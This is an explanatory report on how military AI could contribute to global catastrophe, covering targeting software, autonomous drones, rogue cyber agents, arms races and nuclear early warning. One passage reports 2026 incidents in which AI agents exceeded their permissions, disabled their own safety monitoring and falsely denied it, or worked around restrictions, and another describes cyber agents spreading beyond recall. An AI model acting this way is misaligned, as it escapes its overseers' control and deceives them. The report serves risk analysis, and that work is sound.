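# Military AI and global catastrophic risk: options for reducing the danger and how to rank it among other risks

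## What is military AI, and what counts as a global catastrophe?

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by or for armed forces, from software that schedules truck repairs to drones that pick their own targets. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that severely harms people across much of the world. Military AI could contribute to such an event because armed forces hold the most destructive weapons and are now using AI to watch for attacks, choose targets and plan responses. Governments, armed forces and AI companies therefore need to decide what they can do to prevent this, and how much money and attention that work deserves compared with work on pandemics, nuclear war from other causes and other global dangers.

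### The range of military AI

Much military AI is not directly connected to weapons. An early success was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which US forces used to schedule transport and supplies in the first Gulf War. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports a claim by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that this program alone paid back thirty years of investment in AI. More recent uses include forecasting when equipment will need maintenance, running wargames and steering uncrewed reconnaissance boats, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). That paper also describes researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China who used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. It cites an estimate that world military spending on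 AI doubled from $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

In cyber operations, armed forces use AI to search software and networks for weaknesses, which they can repair at home or exploit abroad. A military cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out such operations for a state with little or no human direction.

Decision-support systems give commanders assessments, targets or options, and leave the decision to them. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes these systems as central to most modern armed forces, and treats them and automated weapons as the two main categories of military AI.

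The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a well-documented example. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how US forces used the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It then marks possible targets, identifies the unit best placed to strike each one, and proposes a course of action, including the munition and line of attack. An officer clicks on a screen to select the target and the means of striking it. From late 2024 the system also included Anthropic's language model, Claude, and commanders could use the combination to list targets by type and rank them by importance. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over terms of use and turned to other companies, including OpenAI.)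 After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran, by the White House's count, or about one every four minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Critics question how meaningful those decisions are at that pace, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

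The evidence that AI has already caused serious targeting errors is weaker. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school stood on the site of a former military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that its use had changed. Klare considers AI's role in the strike unclear, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the more likely explanation.

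### Autonomy is a matter of degree

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Few weapons fall cleanly on one side of that line. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the three levels in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons:

- With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Many guided missiles work this way.
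- With a human "on the loop", the weapon can engage targets by itself, while an operator monitors it and can halt the attack.
- With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

The levels depend on the human's role and have little to do with how advanced the machine is. Homing torpedoes of the Second World War steered themselves towards the sound of a ship. The American Patriot air-defence system has long had a fully automatic mode, so its crew can move a battery from one level to another by changing a setting. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 weapon systems in service that could engage targets without a human operator.

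The war in Ukraine is pushing weapons towards greater autonomy. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have a reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves, although fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis,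 2026).

Whether any of these drones is "fully" autonomous depends on the test. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous but concludes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. Both statements can be true if end-to-end autonomy is the stricter standard. CSIS uses that term for a machine that receives a goal from a commander, then plans its own route, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike. A drone could fall short of that and still pass the Pentagon's test, which requires only that the weapon select and engage targets by itself.

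A second dispute is over whether targeting software counts as a weapon. Georgia Tech's article classes Maven as decision support because humans make the final choice. CSIS argues that this may change, because programs that combine sensor data and assign targets will soon be able to do so without an operator, and that the Pentagon should then treat the software itself as a weapon. The US government reopened the question on 5 June 2026, when a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. As of March 2026, the directive did not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the categories.

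A weapon's autonomy is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A nuclear missile that a human crew launches can kill far more people than a drone that chooses its own target.

### How large is a global catastrophe?

Researchers set different thresholds for a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues begin from an early and influential definition by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which an event that kills 10,000 people, such as a major earthquake, might not qualify. An event that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars of economic loss qualifies, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. Maas and colleagues set their own threshold between those two death tolls, requiring at least one million deaths within minutes to several years, across at least several regions. Other researchers require the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population,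 which today means over 800 million people.

For many global risks, the choice of definition hardly matters, because the scenarios under study kill hundreds of millions of people and meet almost any definition. Weapons produce more borderline cases. Suppose that a war spreads across three regions and that fifteen nuclear weapons hit cities, each killing as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, which killed at least 140,000. The total of 2.1 million deaths would make the war a global catastrophe by Maas and colleagues' definition. It would fall well short of a threshold of 10 million deaths, though the destruction of fifteen cities might still qualify it under the alternative threshold of 10 trillion dollars in economic losses. To kill a tenth of humanity, the war would have to be almost 400 times as deadly. If all fifteen weapons fell within one region, the war would not meet Maas and colleagues'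 definition either, because the deaths would be too geographically concentrated.

From here on, "global catastrophe" means at least one million deaths across several regions, unless a source uses a different threshold. The lower figure suits a study of military AI because it includes a limited nuclear war. But more possible events would kill at least one million people than at least 800 million, so the probability of a catastrophe is higher under the lower threshold. Comparing probabilities based on the two thresholds without adjustment would therefore exaggerate the danger from weapons.

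Existential risk, the most extreme part of this range, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition, under which the outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper adopts a later definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, which refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include outcomes other than extinction, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a lasting worldwide tyranny. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

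### Direct causes and risk factors

A direct cause produces the deaths itself, as a pathogen does in a pandemic. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to survive, though it may not cause one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take the idea of a risk factor from Ord and illustrate it with war between great powers. Even if such a war did not threaten humanity's survival, it could push the countries involved towards using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or towards funding new and more dangerous ones.

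Military AI could be either a direct cause of a global catastrophe or a risk factor for one. A huge swarm of armed drones would be a direct cause if it killed a million people. A program that mistakes a harmless radar signal for a missile kills nobody directly, but it becomes a risk factor if a government acts on the mistake. Maas and colleagues consider AI more serious as a risk factor because they find the greatest danger in its combination with nuclear weapons.

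Military AI can be a risk factor even when it works as designed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw on earlier work that separates misuse and accidents from structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the conditions in which people make decisions. For example, if one country's AI lets it plan strikes in minutes, its rival has less time to think in a crisis. They also suggest that the belief that a race is under way could discourage cooperation between states, weaken safety precautions and create pressure to invest in autonomous weapons. They describe plausible causal routes but do not estimate how likely any of them is.

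The distinction matters when ranking risks. If a false alarm from an AI system sets off a nuclear war, the deaths are attributable to both nuclear war and military AI, so a ranking that adds the two as separate risks will count those deaths twice.

### Nuclear command and control

False alarms matter most in nuclear command and control, often written NC3 to include communications. This consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to order nuclear strikes and to prevent unauthorised ones. In outline, satellites and radars detect a possible launch, officers judge whether it is real, and advisers brief the head of government. If the leader decides to strike, an order goes out with codes that prove its origin, which crews check before they fire. A valid order must get through even while the country is under attack, yet no weapon may go off by mistake or without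 permission, and these two demands are in tension.

AI can be used at several points in this chain other than the launch order. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, says it could lead to miscalculation in early warning, intelligence analysis and missile defence. Intelligence analysis and missile defence also serve purposes outside nuclear command, so a rule covering only the launch decision would leave out much of the relevant software.

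### Where risk management can act

Governments can intervene at four points as a disaster develops. For example, an AI system might wrongly report incoming missiles during a tense week between two nuclear powers.

To prevent the hazard, engineers can test the system under unusual conditions, and commanders can wait for a different kind of sensor to confirm its report before treating it as a warning. If a false report gets through, the two governments can keep the situation from escalating. A hotline lets one leader ask the other what is happening, and a rule against immediate retaliation gives them time to talk. If some weapons are fired, governments can try to limit the harm, for example by ending the exchange early or sheltering people from fallout. Recovery depends on what countries stored and planned beforehand, such as food reserves, spare parts for power grids and ways to farm in a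 damaged environment.

Some of these measures depend more than others on what causes the danger. Better testing of warning software helps only with failures of that software, so its value depends on how much AI contributes to the danger. A hotline helps in any crisis between the two states that share it. A food reserve can feed people after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a failed harvest, so a government can justify paying for one without first settling how dangerous military AI is.

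## Could military AI cause a global catastrophe without nuclear weapons?

Maas and colleagues find the greatest danger where military AI meets nuclear weapons, but military AI might also cause a catastrophe without them. Small autonomous weapons could kill very large numbers of people. A military cyber agent could spread so widely that nobody could recall it, and then damage power and water supplies. Rival states could rush unsafe AI into service and lose control of it. Researchers have argued for each possibility, with good evidence for some premises and very little for others.

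### Mass attacks by small autonomous weapons

A "slaughterbot" is a very small drone that finds a person without human help and kills with a bullet or a small explosive charge. Anthony Aguirre, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against such weapons, argues that they would be weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons that let one person directly kill many people with very little support. Guns and tanks do not qualify because killing ten times as many people with them takes roughly ten times as many soldiers, a limit that does not apply to drones that need no pilot.

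Aguirre assumes that mass production could cut the price of a drone to about $100. If half of all attacks succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling that to cover delivery gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. On the same assumptions, killing one million people would take two million drones and $400 million. Maas and colleagues repeat the $40 million estimate but write "casualties", which often includes the wounded, while Aguirre counts only deaths.

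The price and the success rate are guesses about future technology, but the conclusion about cost holds even if both are far off. If a drone costs $500 and only one attack in twenty succeeds, each death costs $20,000 including delivery. A million deaths would then take 20 million drones and $20 billion, which a major military power could afford.

It is less clear why a major power would want to use swarms this way. Maas and colleagues object that states already have other ways to kill on this scale, and that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most of them. They cite a price of $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads. Aguirre's post estimates that a single 100-kiloton strike on San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. If each of the three warheads killed that many, the missile would cost about $80 per death, a fifth of the figure for drones.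 This leaves out the billions of dollars a state must first spend to develop nuclear weapons. Drones also need no uranium or plutonium, which governments control closely. The objection is therefore strong for states with nuclear arsenals but weaker for others.

Their objection about production is much weaker now. They relied on a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020 alone, so Maas and colleagues accepted that the civilian industry could supply a global attack if it made nothing else. They still took the small military market as a sign that armed forces would struggle to obtain enough weapons. They added that a confrontation between well-matched states could change this quickly, as the war in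 Ukraine has since done.

Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of Ukraine's parliament, estimates that Ukraine will make eight to nine million FPV drones in 2026 (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone steers by the picture from its camera. The same article reports a Ukrainian military estimate that Russia plans to make more than seven million in 2026, three million more than in 2025. President Zelenskyy says Ukraine makes ten million drones of all types a year, and he wants to double that (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, expects Russia to use 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027 (Билык, *20 миллионов дронов*, 2026).

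These numbers come from Ukraine and its supporters, and the Janes forecast probably counted much larger aircraft, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Even so, two countries together appear to be making more than 15 million small attack drones a year. Scaling Aguirre's calculation up to a million deaths gives two million drones, or about seven weeks of that output, so factory capacity no longer rules out an attack on a catastrophic scale.

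The same war gives a reason to doubt Aguirre's success rate. If Ukraine used eight million FPV drones in a year and half of them each killed someone, four million people would die. The whole war has killed far fewer in almost five years. Many drones attack vehicles and equipment, and soldiers jam them, shoot at them and hide from them. People also adapt a great deal once they know the danger. Firsov says that Russian assault groups, which once numbered 30 to 50 soldiers, now consist of two to four. Civilians caught by surprise would be much easier to kill than soldiers who expect an attack, so the comparison does not show what the rate would be against a city.

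Delivery is a larger obstacle. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (Turchin, 2018) estimates that a small battery-powered drone can fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres. An attacker would therefore need vehicles to carry the drones close to their victims. Turchin expected these vehicles to cost more than the drones, while Aguirre's calculation budgets the same amount for each. A global catastrophe also requires deaths in several regions, so the attacker would have to move drones into many countries before any government noticed. Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could prepare an attack of that size in secret.

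Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres reduce this problem, but armed forces have far fewer of them. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, or roughly 110,000 a year, and plans to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Russia's drone order for 2026 exceeds 100,000, as Katola reported in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). The order presumably covers long-range models, because it is much smaller than Russia's FPV production. Ukrainian intelligence regards it as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences, so Russia evidently expects Ukraine to shoot down many of the drones.

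Turchin sets four conditions under which swarms would become a global catastrophic risk:

- More advanced AI arrives late compared with cheap manufacturing.
- Drones cost less than $1 each.
- Defences lag behind.
- Military powers adopt swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

The price condition is much stricter than a threshold of one million deaths requires, because Turchin's model is about killing every human and assumes at least one drone per person. For a million deaths, $500 drones would be cheap enough. The condition about military strategy matters at either scale, and no state has announced such a strategy.

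Maas and colleagues report that Turchin and David Denkenberger, a researcher on global disasters, have argued that autonomous weapons are more likely to cause broad instability than destruction on the scale of a global catastrophe. *Position: AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* offers a plausible mechanism, arguing that replacing soldiers with machines puts fewer lives at risk in an offensive war and so makes it less politically damaging, which may lead governments to start wars more readily. The Future of Life Institute adds that small autonomous drones would suit assassins and terrorists, whose attacks can have very large political consequences.

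If instability led to a war across several regions, ordinary weapons could kill more than a million people. Autonomous weapons would then be a risk factor, and only some of the deaths would be attributable to military AI. This scenario is more plausible than a single enormous swarm attack because it doesn't require a government to try to kill millions of civilians.

### Cyber agents that nobody can recall

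An autonomous drone stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition. Software has no such limit, and that difference is the starting point for Dubber and Lazar's *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). They compare a single physical weapon that escapes control to an industrial accident. A military cyber agent, by contrast, could copy itself, and they argue that this could turn a local escape into a global emergency. Their argument has four main premises:

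- AI tools can already carry out most stages of a cyberattack with little or no help, so building a fully autonomous agent is mainly a matter of joining them together.
- States have reasons to build such an agent and aim it at electricity, fuel and water. Threatening these services puts pressure on an opponent. An agent that retaliates automatically could also deter attacks on a country that cannot afford nuclear weapons.
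- Competition pushes states to field these agents before they have fully tested them.
- An agent that escaped could spread across networks in many countries and replace the copies that defenders removed, so nobody could be certain of having eliminated it.

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent. They considered the last stage of an operation, where the agent must decide for itself how to achieve its aim, "the weakest link". AI systems had succeeded mainly in simplified tests.

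That gap has since narrowed. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. METR's tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers, which is easier than a covert operation against people who fight back. Even so, the claim that AI cannot sustain a long operation offers little reassurance.

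The premise about spreading is less certain. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a large model would run slowly if its parts sat on distant and unreliable machines, though they expect well-funded states to overcome this within a few years. Sceptics also say that the volume of network traffic would give the agent away. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes of data without being detected in time. These thefts show that large transfers can go unnoticed, but a thief only has to avoid detection until the data is copied. An agent that causes blackouts reveals its presence and then has to survive a determined search.

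The weakest step now is the one from damage to catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar use a broad definition of catastrophic risk from the legal scholar Richard Posner, which covers unlikely events that inflict "enormous losses" and places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end. They do not estimate how many people a rogue agent would kill. Their best historical evidence is WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple pieces of malicious software that crossed the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage. That is about one seven-hundredth of the $10 trillion in Bostrom and Ćirković's definition of a global catastrophe, and neither outbreak caused mass deaths. To kill a million people, a more capable agent would have to cut off power, water or fuel in several regions for long enough that people died of thirst, cold, hunger or lack of medical care. It would also have to defeat repeated attempts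 to restore those services. That is conceivable, but it needs an argument about how societies cope with long outages, and the paper does not supply one. (An attack on nuclear command systems could do harm much faster, by making nuclear war more likely.)

Dubber and Lazar propose three kinds of counter-measure. One is to slow the spread of these agents. They say governments should guard the agents against leaks and never give them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models that can attack networks on their own. Leaks are a serious concern. A group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon used them. These controls can delay the spread, but a single leak could defeat them.

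For defence, they recommend AI systems that watch for unusual behaviour in networks and industrial controls, and research on ways to disable a hostile agent. These systems would have to cope with an opponent that changes its methods, so their value depends on whether defenders' AI keeps pace with attackers'.

The remaining measures would help essential services keep running when their networks fail. Operators can divide networks into separate parts so an intruder in the water system cannot reach the power grid. They can also keep manual controls, paper copies of critical records and recovery plans that work offline. These measures address the step from damage to mass death. If staff can run a water plant by hand, people will have water even while an agent remains on the internet. The measures would also help against criminals and ordinary equipment failures. Dubber and Lazar admit that the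 advice is old and that operators often ignore it because of the cost.

They doubt that an international ban on cyber weapons would work. A state can build such weapons cheaply and deny having them, and inspectors could not examine them without learning the software flaws they exploit.

### Racing to deploy unsafe AI

In the cyber argument, competition gives states a reason to skip testing. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, called the wider problem "technology roulette". As Maas and colleagues explain it, states seeking an advantage over their rivals may put developing technology ahead of safety, and so adopt unsafe AI too early.

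Every state might be safer if all of them tested their systems thoroughly. But a state that delays alone risks falling behind, so each has a reason to deploy early whatever the others do. Suppose each hurried deployment carries a 1% chance of a serious loss of control, a risk that a government might accept once. If states make 50 such deployments between them, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one serious loss of control is about 40%, and the consequences could reach countries that took no part in the race.

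Commanders want to know how their own weapons will behave, but the Future of Life Institute points out that an enemy can exploit a weapon that behaves predictably. When autonomous weapons fight each other, armed forces therefore have reason to make them less predictable and faster. The weapons could come to interact too quickly for people to intervene, and a state that slowed its own weapons down to allow intervention would be at a disadvantage.

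In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine teams competing to launch an AI that can improve itself. If one team learns that another has begun, it may start its own system before it is ready. They calculate that if a thousand teams succeeded at random times over a year, about eight hours would separate the first success from the second, leaving no time for careful testing. They concede that this is an extreme case because most AI teams are working on narrower systems.

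Competition makes premature deployment of military AI more likely, but armed forces also have reasons to be cautious, so it is not inevitable. A weapon that behaves erratically endangers the side that uses it. Maas and colleagues note that early versions of a technology are often too unreliable to be useful in war, and that a well-publicised accident can slow or stop a programme. However, they also point out that many armed forces lack clear safety standards for buying AI.

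In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded their permissions. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In two other cases, OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked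 around a restriction instead of stopping.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The 2026 incidents were deviations, judging by their reported effects. A catastrophe that killed a million people would usually be a bounded loss of control.

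The incidents do show that even agents run by leading AI companies can cross boundaries on real systems while doing ordinary tasks, and that the owner of an affected system may not find out for months. A military agent that misread its permissions in the same way could do much more harm, because it might have access to weapons or to an opponent's networks.

These cases do not show how often such failures happen, which would require knowing how many tasks went as intended. They also do not establish that competition was the cause. None of them involved a military system, but the lack of public military cases is only weak evidence of safety, because armed forces keep many of their failures secret.

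Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations give an AI system only the permissions its task requires, and take particular care in high-stakes settings such as the military. But they expect economic and strategic pressure to lead organisations to give AI more access and put it to more sensitive uses. They also warn that AI systems could malfunction even if researchers worked out how to give them the right goals.

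An arms race raises the chance that a state loses control of an AI system, but the system would still need a way to kill on a very large scale. Without nuclear weapons, a runaway drone swarm would have to reach victims in several regions, and a runaway cyber agent would have to keep essential services down for a long time.

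## How could AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

AI could raise the risk that nuclear weapons are used, but it could also lower it, for example by helping officers recognise a false alarm. Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could raise the risk. Some are much more plausible than others, and each depends on how people use the technology.

### The scale of a nuclear war

American war plans from the Cold War indicate how many people a nuclear war could kill. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that a 1955 plan would have killed 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The 1962 plan would have killed about 285 million in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths, including deaths from fallout in neutral countries.

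These estimates leave out famine. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues publicised the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cause cold, drought and crop failure. The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues later argued that 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas, 0.4% of the warheads that then existed, would produce enough smoke to cripple farming worldwide. By one estimate, even a limited war would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by 20–40% in the first five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation.

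Other scientists dispute these models. The outcome depends on how much of each city burns, how much soot reaches the stratosphere and how long it stays there. The dispute matters most for small wars, because an exchange within one region could starve people on other continents if the models are right, but would mostly kill people near the targets if they are wrong. A large war between the United States and Russia would be a global catastrophe either way, because blast, fire and fallout would kill far more than a million people in several regions. It is less clear that such a war would be existential. Some analyses suggest humanity would survive even if more than 90% of people died, but critics reply that the survivors might slowly die out or build a much poorer future.

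Governments now have fewer agreements to limit the danger of nuclear war. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. In May 2026 the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, although its chair had cut the draft text to the treaty's most basic principles. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan.

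### Four kinds of escalation

Maas and colleagues sort the paths to nuclear war with a typology from James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy:

- **Intentional escalation:** a state knowingly escalates because it expects to gain. For example, a government believes that AI has located all of its rival's missiles, so it strikes first.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state acts deliberately but on false information, or without realising how seriously its rival will take the act. For example, a navy sinks a drone that it wrongly believes is about to attack, and the drone's owner treats this as the start of a war.
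- **Catalytic escalation:** a third party provokes a war between two nuclear powers. For example, hackers attack both countries and make each attack appear to come from the other.
- **Accidental escalation:** nuclear escalation occurs without a deliberate and properly informed decision to launch. For example, a software fault and a crew's mistake together cause a missile launch that no leader ordered.

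People often use "accidental nuclear war" for both the second and fourth kinds. In this typology, a leader who orders a launch because of a false alarm has escalated inadvertently, since the order was deliberate. Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* treats inadvertent escalation as the central danger, according to an Arms Control Association review.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) illustrates how quickly such a crisis could grow with a fictional scenario set in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. China's AI systems classify the collision as deliberate and recommend sending drones and readying missile defences. Taiwan's systems classify those moves as aggression and deploy coastal missiles. Officers cannot keep up with the recommendations, and within 48 hours the two sides reach a limited nuclear exchange. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons,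 so a real exchange would require another nuclear power. The scenario shows how one step could lead to the next, but the steps are invented, so it is not evidence of how likely they are.

### Automated launch decisions

A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might give software the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to choose targets after a launch order. If the software then misinterpreted sensor data, nobody would be able to stop it, and the result would be accidental escalation. The closest historical precedent is Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for retaliation.

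*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that states would be more willing to take this risk if they doubted they could retaliate after a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. Autocrats may have a further motive, because software cannot secretly oppose the regime and refuse an order.

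Leaders want to keep the decision to launch for themselves, which is the main reason to doubt that states would fully automate it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. A government would probably not advertise such a project, so the study is only modest evidence. But it fits China's command structure, which gives one person the authority to launch. Fully automated launch therefore seems the least likely of the six routes, at least for states that are confident they could retaliate.

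### Less time to decide

AI can also put pressure on a leader who keeps full authority. As armed forces use it to fight conventional wars faster, a government may fear losing before it can make a considered decision. It might respond by planning to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or by giving commanders advance authority to launch. Either policy leaves less time to discover a mistake, which makes inadvertent and accidental escalation more likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes shorter decision time as the most structurally significant way AI affects stability. It adds that a rival may mistake a pause for weakness, which discourages leaders from taking time to check.

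According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten minutes. People under stress tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later discarded them.

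Nuclear planners already expect stressful decisions and conventional defeats, as Horowitz points out, so faster warfare may change less than it seems. AI could also give leaders more time by detecting a launch sooner. The best-known false alarm of the Cold War shows how AI could make nuclear war either more or less likely.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported an American missile launch, and soon four more. The system reported the attack with its highest level of confidence, Horowitz and colleagues write. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. American missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, so every minute he spent checking left Soviet leaders less time to respond.

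Petrov thought there was a 50/50 chance that the attack was real, and reported a malfunction. He later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket flames.

A modern image-recognition system trained on many pictures of sunlit clouds might have identified the reflections within seconds, so Petrov would not have had to guess. But Oko had been in service for only about a year, so the training pictures might not have included such an unusual reflection. Engineers also have no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from. Horowitz notes that they would have to train a warning system on simulated data, which increases the chance of hidden flaws.

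The same system could have done harm if it had classified the alarm as real. Petrov might have deferred to it, or the Soviet Union might have trusted it enough to remove the officer from the process. Petrov also drew on knowledge that was not in the satellite data when he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. A modern language model can make that argument, unlike a program that only classifies images, but it might not do so reliably in a crisis.

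In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then displayed a realistic attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have accepted the attack as real, because the tape was meant to imitate that data. This is right if the AI received its data through the same computer. But American officers resolved the alarm by checking the satellites and radars directly, which showed no attack, and an AI with its own connection to those sensors could have noticed the mismatch. AI is therefore most useful in early warning as an additional, independent check, and most dangerous if it replaces an existing one.

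### Systems around nuclear command

Nuclear forces depend on systems outside the chain of command, such as power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that move warheads. If AI runs one of these systems and fails, a command centre might lose power or receive misleading data. During a crisis, officers could mistake the failure for the start of an attack. The escalation would be inadvertent if leaders responded deliberately, and accidental if the failure led to an unauthorised launch.

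Lin describes a related danger in space that could arise even if no AI were part of nuclear command. If a state lets an AI attack satellites that guide its enemy's conventional weapons, and those satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that a nuclear first strike is coming.

AI in supporting systems could lead to nuclear war only through a long chain of events, which people can break at several points. Horowitz and colleagues note that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. That record is reassuring about single failures, but it is weaker evidence about a failure during a war between nuclear powers, because such wars have been rare.

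### False information

In 2016 a website published an invented story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear power (Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*). Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the matter went no further.

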